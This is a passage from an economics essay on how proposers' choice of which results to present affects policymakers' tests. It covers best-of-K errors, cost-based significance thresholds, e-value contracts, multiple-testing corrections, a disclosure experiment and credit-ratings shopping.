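Choosing the best draw raises the average error and changes its spread. A policymaker who expects this selection can offset the increase with a higher threshold, so the remaining spread is what matters. When errors are normal, the error in the best of ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with one for a single draw, so the best draw is a more precise guide to merit. When errors are exponential, the standard deviation for the best of ten is 1.24. The exponential distribution's long upper tail means that the best draw is occasionally extremely lucky, and the policymaker has to set a very high threshold to guard against this.

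Gumbel errors are the borderline case. If F(x) is the probability that one error falls below x, then F(x)^K is the probability that all K do. For the Gumbel distribution,

F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), so F(x)^K = exp(−K · e^(−x)) = F(x − log K)

The best of K errors therefore has exactly the same distribution as a single error, shifted up by log K, which is 2.3 units for ten draws. The policymaker raises the threshold by the same amount and gets the same information from the test as it would without selection.

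For other distributions, Di Tillio and colleagues' condition depends on the shape of log(−log F). A larger K benefits the policymaker if this function is concave and harms them if it is convex. The reason can be seen from the function's graph, which slopes downwards. Taking the best of K multiplies −log F by K, so it raises the whole curve by log K, whatever the distribution.

For Gumbel errors the curve is a straight line, so lifting it is the same as sliding it to the right. For normal errors the curve gets steeper as x increases. Once lifted, it passes through any given range of heights over a shorter horizontal distance, so the likely values of the best draw lie closer together. For exponential errors the curve gets less steep, so the likely values move further apart.

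With normal errors, the spread of the best draw keeps shrinking as K grows, and in the limit the policymaker can infer merit exactly from that draw. But it shrinks slowly, and with fifty draws the standard deviation is still 0.46. With exponential errors, the best draw never becomes precise, however large K is, but most of the loss of power occurs within the first ten draws. Power is 32% at ten draws and hardly falls with more.

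The policymaker gets the benefit only if it knows K and resets the threshold to match. The figures in the table also require the draws to be independent. At ρ = 0.5 the best of ten has a standard deviation of 0.82, because part of the luck is common to all the measures. More measures could never bring it below 0.71, so even with thousands of them the ministry would not learn the course's merit exactly.

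It also matters that the policymaker sees the highest draw. Under truncation, the policymaker instead sees a random draw from those above a fixed cutoff. This also favours high results, but Di Tillio and colleagues show that it leaves the policymaker worse off when errors are normally distributed. A provider that shows any flattering figure, rather than its most flattering one, could therefore leave the ministry with less information.

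### When the policymaker doesn't know K

The policymaker rarely knows how many results a proposer looked through, and the number may vary between proposers. Suppose half of all providers have one measure and the other half have ten, with independent normal errors, and the ministry can't tell the two groups apart. If it could, it would set a threshold of 1.645 for the first group and 2.57 for the second, and 80% of all courses with a merit of two standard errors would pass.

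A single threshold for all providers must be about 2.35 to hold the average false pass rate at 5%. The share of these good courses that pass then falls to an average of 68%, with 99% passing if the provider has ten measures and only 36% if it has one. Worthless courses pass 9% of the time with ten measures and 1% with one.

Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, finds a similar transfer from proposers with little data to proposers with a lot. Gao's proposer drops observations instead of measures, and has so many observations that sampling luck hardly matters. Suppose a provider has trained 1,000 people and half of them found work. By leaving out 250 of those who did not, it can show 500 successes among 750 people, the same result as a provider that trained only 750 people, had a two-thirds success rate and reported everyone. The ministry expects providers to leave out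 failures and can't tell the two courses apart, so it is sceptical of both, and the better course suffers even though its provider reported everything.

Dropping people makes the dataset smaller, so a ministry that knew 1,000 people had enrolled would notice that 250 were missing. In Gao's model, proposers can mislead more when the policymaker is less certain how much data they started with, and the policymaker learns the truth when that uncertainty disappears. An enrolment count would therefore be very useful to the ministry, and it is usually much easier to obtain than the results.

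If the proposer decides how many results to collect, the policymaker can at least reason about how many the proposer would find worth collecting. *Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2025, work in progress) studies a proposer who pays a constant amount for each draw and shows only the highest. The policymaker sees neither the number of draws nor the spending. When the proposer knows no more about merit than the policymaker, there is always an equilibrium in which the policymaker learns something from the result.

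The proposer gains nothing on average from this searching. The policymaker expects it and discounts the result accordingly, so its average belief about merit is the same as before it saw any evidence. Yet a proposer who stopped early would look worse than it deserved, because the policymaker would discount its result as though it had kept going. The total cost of searching stays substantial even when each draw costs very little, because the proposer takes so many more draws. If the policymaker could see the number of draws, the total cost would be small when each draw cost little.

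A proposer who knows its own merit can make the result either more or less informative, depending on whether good or bad proposers search more. If the highest results are only slightly more common for good proposals than for bad ones, a bad proposer can imitate a good one with a moderate number of extra draws. It then searches relatively hard, which makes a high result weaker evidence of merit. Every threshold calculated in this section treats the number of draws as unrelated to merit, which the policymaker can't do when proposers know their own merit.

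### An experiment with up to fifty results

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave when both sides know exactly how much choice the proposer has. They recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University and assigned each the role of proposer or policymaker for 30 rounds. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, after the students had had time to learn the game.

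In each round, the computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability, and only the proposer saw which. The urn held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The proposer saw a number of random draws from the urn and could show the policymaker at most one or three of them, depending on the session. The policymaker then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Policymakers earned more for accuracy, while proposers earned more the higher the stated probability, whatever the urn's colour.

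Farina and colleagues measure informativeness as the correlation between the urn's true colour and the policymaker's answer. They also calculate how much a perfect statistician could have learned from the balls that proposers showed, which separates the proposers' behaviour from the policymakers' mistakes.

| Balls shown, out of balls drawn | Predicted | Available from what proposers showed | Achieved by policymakers |
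|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The predictions fall sharply at fifty draws, although more choice helps the policymaker when errors are normal. The reason is that no ball can score higher than A. With one draw, an A makes the urn 82% likely to be red. With ten draws, a yellow urn also produces at least one A 65% of the time, so an A from a proposer who always shows the best ball makes red only 60% likely. With fifty draws nearly every urn produces an A, and seeing one is worthless as evidence. The same would happen to the ministry if it accepted courses on top ratings or simple pass marks and let the provider choose among many of them. (Fishman and Hagerty's theory of limited discretion uses results of this kind.)

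When three balls are shown, the best three of ten draws are more informative than three random draws, because ten draws include at least three As 90% of the time from the red urn and only 7% of the time from the yellow one. With fifty draws, the yellow urn yields at least three As 89% of the time, so the best three are no longer more informative than three random draws. In the experiment, policymakers did far better with three balls than with one when there were ten draws, but not when there were fifty.

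Most proposers behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When they had more draws than they could show, they showed nearly as many balls as they were allowed to, mostly their best ones. A minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best balls when the urn was red. When it was yellow, they held back the As and often showed Ds, although the rules allowed them to show the As. These proposers made up 17% of the total in sessions where proposers could show three of fifty balls, and 9% where they could show three of ten.

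Deception-averse proposers explain much of the gap between the predicted 0.06 and the 0.38 that was available when proposers showed one ball of fifty. An A was still informative because some people would not show one from a yellow urn. A ministry would be unwise to count on similar scruples. In the sessions with three balls out of fifty, deception-averse proposers earned about 14 points a round less than those who played close to the theory, or roughly 17 cents. A provider that could lose its whole programme faces a much greater temptation.

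The policymakers understood that proposers were choosing what to show, but did not discount enough for it. When a proposer showed a single A, the average answer fell from 82% with one draw to 64% with fifty. For equally good messages showing one ball, policymakers lowered their answers by 19 percentage points when the proposer had ten draws instead of one, but given how proposers behaved, they should have lowered them by 29. When three balls were shown, they lowered their answers by 28 points between three draws and fifty, and should have lowered them by 43. Farina and colleagues can account for the pattern by assuming that a fixed share of policymakers take what they see at face value.

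The students made these mistakes even though they knew the number of draws, had played many rounds and saw all the proposer's draws after each one. An official who sees one provider's figures once a year has much less information. If the ministry calculates its threshold from K before any results arrive, the official doesn't have to judge how far to discount an impressive figure, although someone still has to determine K correctly.

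## Making an attempt cost more than a lucky pass is worth

The thresholds so far only limit how many worthless courses pass, on the assumption that their providers will apply. But applying costs money, because a provider has to follow its trainees and a comparison group to get results. A provider that knows its course does nothing will pay for the study only if the chance of a lucky pass is worth more than the study costs. If the ministry can ensure that the study costs more than that chance is worth, such providers won't apply.

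### The cost of a study and the gain from approval

Suppose the study costs £50,000 and renewal is worth £500,000 to the provider. Write c for the cost, b for the gain and F for the false pass rate. The provider pays c whatever the result and gains b only if it passes, so with a worthless course it can expect a profit of

F · b − c

This is negative whenever F is below c/b, which is 10% here. At exactly 10% the provider breaks even, and in the examples below we assume that it then makes no attempt.

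The rule comes from Tetenov's (2016) *An economic theory of statistical testing*. It requires the policymaker to commit to a test first. The proposer, which knows its own merit, then decides whether to pay for a study, and the results arrive only after it has paid.

A good course passes more often than a worthless one, so its provider still has a reason to apply. At the 10% level, the threshold is 1.28 standard errors. A course with a merit of two standard errors passes 76% of the time, giving its provider an expected profit of about £332,000. At the usual 5% level, it would pass only 64% of the time. Providers of worthless courses don't apply at either level, so the stricter test rejects more good courses without keeping out any more worthless ones. Every course that passes in this model has merit, even though the 10% test would pass one worthless course in ten if any applied.

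Tetenov offers this deterrence as a reason to use hypothesis tests, which ordinary decision theory has trouble justifying. An earlier draft of the theory, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), considers other justifications. A 5% level makes sense if every wrong approval is 19 times as bad as every wrong refusal. If the harm also depends on how good or bad the proposal is, the factor has to be 102, which is hard to believe. A policymaker who prepares for the worst possible mix of proposals would never approve anything. But if proposers hold back bad proposals because testing them loses money, even a very pessimistic policymaker can approve some of those submitted.

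The ratio c/b varies widely. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates it for Phase III trials, the last and largest trials before a drug's approval. The average trial cost $119.2 million and the average approved drug brought in about $802 million, so the test level that just deters a company with a worthless drug is 14.9%. At the 5% level, the company would lose about $79 million on average. But drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the ratio to 2.7%. If a worthless drug would sell that well once approved, the company's expected profit from a single test at the 5% level would be about $101 million.

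Both ratios are rough. The $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug, which Tetenov uses in place of profits because another study found the two about equal. The figure also comes from drugs that mostly work. If a worthless drug would sell less well even after approval, its maker has less to gain, and a looser significance level would deter the maker.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) are less reassuring in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. They point out that a company with a worthless drug would choose a small, cheap trial, and they assume a total cost of $50 million. The table shows what such a company could expect under three simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules.

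| What the regulator requires | Worthless drugs that pass | Drug worth $1bn | Drug worth $10bn | Drug worth $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.06% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| Success in one trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The bottom row is a case of selection, because the company needs only the better of two results. For a $10 billion drug, that choice turns an expected loss of $44 million into an expected profit of $444 million. Bates and colleagues say the FDA is usually stricter than this, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not. Their calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which make bluffing less attractive.

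### What free measures do to the rule

The rule works only if F is the false pass rate of the whole procedure. Suppose the ministry tests at the 10% level, expecting one measure, but the provider can present the best of ten independent outcomes from the same £50,000 study. A worthless course then passes 65% of the time, and its provider can expect a profit of about £276,000. If the outcomes are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the course passes 40% of the time and the expected profit is still about £150,000.

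Choosing which measure to present does more harm here than in the earlier calculations, where the mix of proposals was fixed. Suppose there are twenty potential providers of worthless courses for every provider of a good one. With one fixed measure, none of the twenty applies. If they can choose among ten independent measures, all twenty apply and about thirteen pass, so about 93% of the courses the ministry renews are worthless.

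To keep them away, the ministry has to bring the pass rate for the best of ten measures back down to 10%. The calculation that restored the 5% rate now gives a level of 1.05% per measure, which raises the threshold from 1.28 to 2.31 standard errors.

A stricter threshold can deter honest providers. Suppose a provider has only one measure and its course has a merit of one standard error. At a threshold of 1.28 the course passes 39% of the time, and applying is clearly worthwhile. At 2.31 it passes 9.5% of the time, so the provider expects to lose about £2,000 and doesn't apply. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues more generally that the significance level should not be much stricter than the ratio of cost to gain requires.

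### Paying for every attempt

Selection stops being profitable if every new result costs as much as the first. Suppose the provider must run a fresh £50,000 study in another town for each attempt, and stops as soon as one passes. If a worthless course passes each time with probability p, and its provider makes N attempts on average, it passes with probability N · p and spends N · c. Its expected profit is

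N · (p · b − c)

If one attempt loses money on average, so does any number of them. At the 10% level, a provider willing to make up to ten attempts would pass 65% of the time. It would run 6.5 studies on average and spend about £326,000 on them, which equals the value of its chance of renewal. Tetenov makes the same point about repeated trials. Hossain and colleagues also expect a well-chosen threshold to discourage p-hacking, but only to the extent that collecting data is costly.

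So the ministry can leave the level at 10% even though a determined provider could get a worthless course through most of the time. (McCloskey and Michaillat's threshold is meant to limit false passes among researchers who do keep trying.) But providers of good courses will often find a second attempt worthwhile. A course with a merit of two standard errors passes 76% of the time at the first attempt and 94% within two.

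Measuring another outcome in the same study costs much less than running a new study. Once the provider has found its trainees again, asking about certificates as well as earnings might cost £2,500. Suppose the provider can test ten independent outcomes. The first costs £50,000 and each further one costs £2,500, which the provider pays only if all the earlier ones have failed. The highest level per measure that deters the provider is then about 1.5%, compared with 1% if the extra outcomes are free and 10% if each costs as much as the first.

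### How costs grow with the number of tests

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, work out how the level should depend on costs in general. In their main example, a company tests one drug in several groups of patients, or several treatments in one experiment, and gains b for each success. Let C(K) be the cost of a study with K tests. If nothing works and each test has level α, the company expects K · α · b in return for C(K). It therefore breaks even when α equals C(K) / (K · b). Dividing this by the level for a single test removes the gain:

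α(K) = α(1) × [C(K) / C(1)] × 1/K

If the whole cost is fixed, C(K) equals C(1) and the formula gives the Bonferroni correction. If the cost is proportional to the number of tests, the last two factors cancel and no correction is needed, because the company pays the full cost of each extra chance to pass.

Drug trials lie between these extremes. Viviano and colleagues use data on 31,000 US trials, which show that 46% of the cost of an average Phase III trial is fixed. They assume that a typical trial covers three groups of patients. Starting from a 5% level for a single test, they get the levels in the middle column.

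| Number of tests | All costs fixed | Estimated drug trial costs | Costs proportional to tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Very many | close to 0 | 1.4% | 5% |

In development economics, extra treatments are cheaper. The same team analysed funding proposals submitted to the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, which pays for experiments in low-income countries. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of treatments raises a project's cost by only 9% to 16%. With two treatments, the appropriate significance level for each would then be about 2.7% to 2.9%, not far above the Bonferroni figure. Adding a survey question probably costs less than adding a treatment, so the job-training provider's results should need a correction even closer to the full Bonferroni one.

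The formula also suggests that tests need a joint correction only if they share costs. Two papers that draw on one experiment therefore need a joint correction, but two unrelated experiments in the same paper don't. This rule addresses an objection statisticians sometimes raise, that if researchers must correct for every test in a paper, they should also correct for every test in their careers. It also gives a proposer a reason to present one study as several, since each would then face a looser threshold. Viviano and colleagues expect a regulator to catch this more easily when the same drug appears in several applications than when different drugs share one group of patients.

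Their model assumes that the proposer names its tests in advance and reports them all, so it doesn't cover a provider that hides some of its outcomes. The basic version also assumes that every success brings a further reward, whereas the job-training provider needs only one success. The paper's extension to researchers who need a certain number of successes covers that case. If one success is enough, the chance of at least one false success can be at most c/b, the condition that gave 1.05% for ten free measures. The formula for separate rewards gives 1%, so the difference is small here. It is more important that the ministry knows K, for instance because it has published a list of the outcomes it accepts.

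Testing several outcomes of one treatment is a different problem, because the policymaker has only one decision to make. An earlier version of the paper, *(When) should you adjust inferences for multiple hypothesis testing?* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021), recommends a single test of a weighted index of the outcomes. If the outcomes measure the same thing, the weights should make the index as precise as possible. For two independent outcomes with standard errors of one and two, that means weights of 80% and 20%. If the outcomes are separate benefits, such as health and education, the weight on each should reflect how much the policymaker values it.

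If the ministry tests an index, the threshold for passing should be lower when the provider collects more outcomes. Suppose that measuring ten outcomes instead of one raises the cost of the provider's study from £50,000 to £60,000. The provider still has only one chance to pass, so the ministry can test the index at a significance level of 12% instead of 10%, and may need to if it wants providers to collect the extra data. If the provider could present its best outcome instead, the ministry would have to test each outcome at about 1.3%.

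### Letting the proposer bet on its result

The rule requires the ministry to know what renewal is worth to the provider, which the provider usually knows better. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the yes-or-no decision with a limit on how much the proposer may earn. Under their statistical contract, the proposer chooses a rule that assigns a limit to each possible result, then pays for the study. The result determines which limit applies.

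The policymaker allows any rule under which the average limit for a worthless proposal is no more than the cost of the study. Dividing the limit by the cost gives what statisticians call an e-value, which is never negative and averages at most 1 if the proposal has no merit. It is like the payout on a £1 bet that the proposal works, at odds that are fair or worse if it doesn't. A large e-value is strong evidence of merit because a worthless proposal seldom produces one.

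The proposer pays c and may earn up to c · E, where E is the e-value, so its profit is at most c · (E − 1). For a worthless proposal this averages zero or less, so a proposer that knows its proposal is worthless will not submit it.

A simple e-value pays 10 when the result passes a test at the 10% level and nothing otherwise. With a £50,000 study, the provider may earn £500,000 if it passes, which is the example at the start of this section. Other e-values rise gradually with the result. For a result of X standard errors, one possibility is

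E = exp(2X − 2)

This is the probability of the result if merit is two standard errors, divided by its probability if merit is zero.

| Result in standard errors | E-value | Limit on earnings after a £50,000 study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | £6,800 |
| 1 | 1 | £50,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | £369,000 |
| 3 | 55 | £2.7 million |

Bates and colleagues prove that if the policymaker knows nothing about the mix of proposals, it does best in the worst case only when every rule it allows is an e-value multiplied by the cost. It doesn't have to list all these rules, because it can let the proposer suggest one and check only that rule's average for a worthless proposal.

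A provider that knows its merit and wants the highest expected earnings will choose an all-or-nothing test at the level c/b, the cost of the study divided by what the provider could earn. A provider that could earn £500,000 will choose the 10% level. One that could earn £5 million will choose 1%, because a £5 million licence at the 10% level would be worth £500,000 on average to a worthless course, ten times the cost of the study. The provider therefore sets the right threshold itself, and the ministry doesn't have to find out what renewal is worth. But the ministry must be able to cap earnings. That is easy if it pays for the courses, but the FDA, for example, doesn't control the profits on the drugs it approves.

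Under the theory, a proposer must choose its rule before it sees the results, which rules out picking a measure afterwards. Suppose the provider has ten independent outcomes and calculates the all-or-nothing e-value for each. The highest of the ten averages 6.5 for a worthless course, so it isn't an e-value and no longer deters anyone.

The average of ten e-values is an e-value, however, even if the outcomes are correlated. If one outcome has an e-value of 20 and the other nine average 0.5, the average of all ten is 2.45 and the provider may earn up to £122,500. Based on the best outcome alone, the limit would have been £1 million. If the provider will report only its best outcome, the ministry can divide that e-value by ten. This is also safe because e-values can't be negative, so a tenth of the highest is never more than the average of all ten. Dividing by ten is a form of the Bonferroni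 correction, and it again requires the ministry to know how many outcomes there were.

### Stopping when the results look good

A provider can also gain from choosing when to stop. If it tests a worthless course at the 5% level after half its trainees have finished, and tests again at the end if the course failed the first time, the course passes about 8% of the time. More tests along the way would raise the rate further.

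Bates and colleagues extend their contracts to studies that run in stages. Before each stage, the proposer may stop, or pay for more data and choose an e-value for that stage. If it hasn't yet used any of its licence, the new limit is

new limit = (old limit + cost of this stage) × e-value of this stage

Suppose the provider pays £25,000 for the first stage and gets an e-value of 4. It may stop there and earn up to £100,000. If it pays another £25,000 to continue, the second e-value multiplies £125,000 (the £100,000 limit plus the new payment), so an e-value of 3 would raise the limit to £375,000 and one of 0.1 would cut it to £12,500. For a worthless course, the e-value at each stage averages at most 1, so on average the provider gets back no more than it has paid in, however it decides when to stop.

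This also allows an honest change of measure. If the first stage suggests that the course helps people gain certificates but not find jobs, the provider can bet on certificates in the second stage. Only new trainees count towards that bet, so a lucky first-stage result for certificates doesn't help the provider. The cap matters little to a provider with a good course, because the e-value tends to grow exponentially with the amount of data and soon exceeds what the provider could earn anyway.

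### Proposers who are unsure or cautious

So far we have assumed that the provider knows whether its course works. Most providers only have an opinion, and some will apply even though their course is probably worthless. Suppose good courses pass 80% of the time, worthless ones pass 5% of the time, and c/b is still 10%. A provider that believes its course has a 93% chance of being worthless would expect to break even by applying. If all providers correctly held that belief, 47% of the courses that passed would be worthless, even though no provider was bluffing.

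There is a simple upper limit to this share. A provider whose beliefs are accurate applies only if its overall chance of passing is at least c/b, and the part of that chance that comes from the course being worthless is at most F. The share of worthless courses among those that pass can therefore be no higher than

F / (c/b)

At F = 5% the limit is 50%. To be sure that no more than a tenth of the courses it renews are worthless, the ministry would need F = 1%. If the provider can choose among ten independent measures, the ministry would have to test each at the 0.1% level, which is a threshold of 3.09 standard errors. A course that improves all ten outcomes by two standard errors would still pass 77% of the time.

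Tetenov reaches a more favourable result by asking instead whether the policymaker loses on average from the proposals that uncertain proposers choose to test. With normal errors, a test at the level c/b prevents such losses if each extra unit of merit adds no more to the proposer's gain than the one before. The policymaker can still lose when a great success brings the proposer a disproportionate gain. In Tetenov's example, a proposal has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being beneficial. Approval is worth nothing to the proposer if the proposal is harmful, and twenty times the cost of the trial if it is beneficial. The proposer expects to profit from testing it, but the policymaker expects a loss.

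Providers may also dislike risk. A charity with £60,000 in reserves might value every doubling of its money equally. If the £50,000 study failed, it would have £10,000 left. It would therefore apply only if its chance of passing were at least 46%, although 10% would be enough to break even on average. At the 10% significance level, a course with a merit of one standard error passes 39% of the time, so the charity would not apply, even though the study's expected profit is about £144,000. A large company with the same course would apply. Bates and colleagues show that if a contract deters proposers who care only about average profit from submitting worthless proposals, it also deters cautious proposers from doing so. However, some cautious proposers with good proposals stay away too.

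### How much leniency the ministry can afford

A policymaker that has some idea of the mix of proposals might do better with a threshold slightly too low to deter every bad proposal. Tetenov proves that this is always true when merit varies continuously. Lowering the threshold slightly from the fully deterrent level brings in only a few more proposals with almost exactly zero merit, which do almost no harm, and it gives every good proposal a better chance of passing. As the share of bad proposals approaches 100%, the best threshold approaches the fully deterrent one.

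Leniency is much more dangerous if there are many worthless courses and approving any of them does real harm. Suppose again that there are twenty potential providers of worthless courses for every good course with a merit of two standard errors, and that the measure is fixed. None of the twenty applies at the 10% level, but all of them apply at 11%, and 74% of the courses that pass are then worthless.

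The ministry could make the same mistake by overestimating what the study costs. When the true ratio of cost to gain is uncertain, it is safer to guess too low, as Viviano and colleagues advise. Testing at 8% instead of 10% lowers the good course's chance of passing only from 76% to 72%, and it still deters the others if the study costs £40,000.

### Fees, deposits and fines

The ministry can raise the cost of an attempt instead of changing the threshold. Suppose it keeps the usual 5% level and the provider can present the best of ten independent outcomes. A worthless course then passes 40% of the time, which gives its provider an expected profit of about £151,000. An application fee of that size would remove the expected profit, but providers of good courses would have to pay it too.

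A deposit that the provider loses only if its course fails would have to be larger, about £252,000, because a worthless course would sometimes pass and its provider would get the money back. The provider of a good course would almost always get it back, since a course that improves every outcome by two standard errors almost never fails when its provider can pick the best of ten. But a small charity may not have £252,000 to deposit, however good its course is.

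Tetenov considers proposers that gain more from approval the better their proposal is. If they also knew their merit exactly, payment could replace the test. The policymaker could approve anyone who spends as much as approval is worth to a proposer with zero merit, since only those with something better would find this worthwhile. If proposers are unsure of their merit, or would earn as much from a bad proposal as from a good one, the policymaker still needs the evidence. Governments sometimes want to lower the cost of an attempt instead, and Tetenov gives the example of the US Orphan Drug Act, which made drugs for rare conditions cheaper to test and more profitable. Such a policy encourages useful research, but it also lowers c/b, so the test has to become stricter to deter bad proposals as well as before.

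A fine can target selection itself. The ministry could ask the provider to declare every outcome it has looked at, raise the threshold to match, and punish anyone who leaves some out. Suppose the provider of a worthless course declares one outcome, presents the best of ten, and passes at the 5% level. If an audit then finds the other nine, the provider loses the £500,000 renewal and pays a fine. The fine that makes this unprofitable depends on how often audits succeed:

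| Chance that an audit finds the hidden outcomes | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | £1.4 million |
| 50% | £251,000 |
| 75% | almost none |

Raising the chance of detection works better than raising the fine, because a provider that can't pay £1.4 million has no reason to fear the full amount. Large fines also make honest mistakes expensive. The auditor would need the provider's questionnaires and data files to find hidden outcomes.

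A fine doesn't help against a lasting gap that only the provider knows about. If the gap in employers' ratings is one standard error and the provider truthfully declares that measure, a worthless course passes 39% of the time at the 10% level, for an expected profit of about £144,000. E-values also fail, because the ministry, unaware of the gap, calculates the average payout for a worthless course as if the gap were zero.

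## Relying on an outside certifier

The ministry could accept results only from independent evaluators, instead of fining or deterring providers. These evaluators gain nothing from a renewal, so an honest one has no reason to hide a bad outcome. But a provider that can hire several evaluators and show the ministry only the most favourable report is still choosing which result to present. If it hires two evaluators whose errors are independent, a worthless course is as likely to pass as it would be if the provider chose between two independent measures of its own.

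Most of the research on this problem concerns credit ratings. A bank or company that wants to sell bonds (the issuer) pays a rating agency such as Moody's or S&P to assess how likely the bonds are to be repaid. The issuer is the proposer, the investors who decide what to pay are the policymaker, and a rating is a measure. Before paying for an official rating, the issuer can ask for a private, provisional one and try another agency if that rating is too low. People in finance call this ratings shopping.

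### How unbiased ratings become too high

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. In their model, each of two agencies estimates a bond's value with an error that averages zero. The issuer sees one estimate, decides whether to buy the other, and publishes both, one or neither before investors bid for the bonds.

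Suppose a bond is worth £100 and each rating has an independent, normal error with a standard deviation of £5. The higher of the two ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. Their average is correct on average, and the gap has an expected size of 2σ/√π, so the higher rating overstates the bond's value by

σ/√π ≈ 0.56 × σ

That is £2.82 here. If the standard deviation were £1, the overstatement would be only 56p.

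Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset complex if its ratings are noisy. They use complexity to explain why inflated ratings became a concern only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying the agencies since the 1970s. Agencies tend to agree about ordinary corporate bonds, but securities built from thousands of mortgages are much harder to rate. Sales of one such product, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Skreta and Veldkamp cite evidence that complex CDOs defaulted significantly more often than corporate bonds with the same ratings.

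An issuer with two ratings sometimes publishes both. Investors dislike risk, so they pay less than a single rating suggests, and a second rating makes them more certain. If we leave aside interest and publication fees, the model's price formulas imply that publishing the lower rating raises the price if that rating is above what investors would pay based on the higher one alone. Suppose the higher rating is £104 and investors would pay £101 based on that rating alone. The issuer would publish a second rating of £102, because it would raise the price, but hide one of £97, because it would lower the price. Noisier ratings are further apart, which makes hiding the lower one more attractive.

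When ratings are very precise, an issuer can also choose to publish only one, because a second would add too little information to justify its fee. The bias is then tiny. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, an issuer with average results publishes one rating at low complexity, both at moderate complexity, and only the better one at high complexity. The bias disappears when ratings become so noisy that nobody buys them.

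Shopping for ratings can also make issuers prefer complexity. An issuer that can publish only its best rating may gain when the ratings differ more, so it may design a more complicated security. If it had to publish every rating, it would want its bonds to be easy to rate, since that reduces investors' uncertainty.

The bias raises prices only if investors take published ratings at face value, as Skreta and Veldkamp assume. They argue that even rational investors might have done so for a while, because past data came mostly from simple assets whose ratings had little bias. They also accept that the misratings before the financial crisis may have been bad luck that affected many ratings at once. If the agencies shared mistaken assumptions, both ratings would have been too high, and publishing both would not have helped.

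### More agencies or a different customer

Competition among agencies gives the issuer more ratings to choose from. The best of five independent ratings overstates value by 1.16 standard deviations on average, about twice as much as the better of two. Skreta and Veldkamp prove that if issuers publish only their best rating, adding agencies can increase the bias and never reduces it. The bias stays the same if issuers don't buy more ratings, but competition may encourage issuers to buy more by making provisional ratings cheaper. The effect is smaller if agencies make similar errors. When the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.9, the best of five ratings is too high by 0.37 standard deviations on average.

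Agencies may also compete by giving generous ratings. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) cites a report that Moody's share of the market for rating commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards. Skreta and Veldkamp mostly set this conflict of interest aside to show that removing it would not eliminate the bias. A single regulated agency that rated every bond would make shopping impossible, but they point out that it would have little incentive to produce reliable ratings.

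Investors could pay for the ratings instead. An investor deciding how much to bid has no reason to ignore an unfavourable rating. Some pension funds can buy only bonds above a certain grade, so they might like a generous rating that lets them buy, but even they would use everything they knew when deciding how much to pay.

Getting investors to buy ratings at all is difficult. Suppose a rating costs £100,000 to produce and is worth £5,000 to each of 100 funds. If all of them buy it, they pay £1,000 each and are better off. But a fund that expects no one else to buy would have to pay the whole £100,000, so it doesn't buy either. The market can therefore collapse even though the rating is worth £500,000 in total. Funds are also tempted to let others pay, because they can learn something about the rating from the price that better-informed investors offer for the rated asset. Skreta and Veldkamp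 conclude that biased ratings may be better than none, although a large investor might find a rating worth buying alone.

Like that large investor, the ministry can hire one evaluator itself, name the measure and receive every result, so the provider cannot choose which results to present. But the ministry then pays £50,000 for each study, and a provider with a worthless course no longer risks its own money by applying.

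### When investors know how many ratings the issuer bought

Sangiorgi and Spatt assume that investors understand shopping and allow for it. In their model, neither the issuer nor the investors know at first whether a project is good, and the agencies report honestly. In one of their examples, put in pounds, a project costs £1 million and returns £2 million if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and 40% of projects are good. Each of two agencies gives a high or a low rating and is right 90% of the time.

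A project with one high rating is 86% likely to be good, and a project with two is 98% likely. If the two ratings disagree, the chance that the project is good returns to 40%, so it is worth only £800,000 and should not go ahead.

Suppose investors can see which ratings the issuer has bought. If it bought two and publishes one, they conclude the other is low, since the issuer would have published a high one. (Kasy and Spiess's policymaker treats missing results the same way.) The issuer therefore gains nothing by hiding a rating, and it publishes everything it has bought. It also has no reason to buy a second rating unless the information is worth the fee.

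Suppose investors see only what the issuer publishes. If they believed that an issuer with one high rating had bought only that one, they would pay £1.71 million for the project. The issuer could secretly buy a second rating. If that were high too, the price would rise to £1.96 million, and if it were low, the issuer could hide it and still get £1.71 million. This opportunity is worth £196,000 to the issuer, but the second rating is worth only £43,000 as a way to prevent a bad investment. If the rating costs less than £196,000, the issuer will buy it, and the investors' belief will be wrong.

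In the equilibrium that Sangiorgi and Spatt calculate for this example, 68% of issuers with a high first rating buy a second. Investors who see only one high rating can't tell whether a low one is missing, so they pay £1.43 million. They don't lose money on average, but three problems remain:

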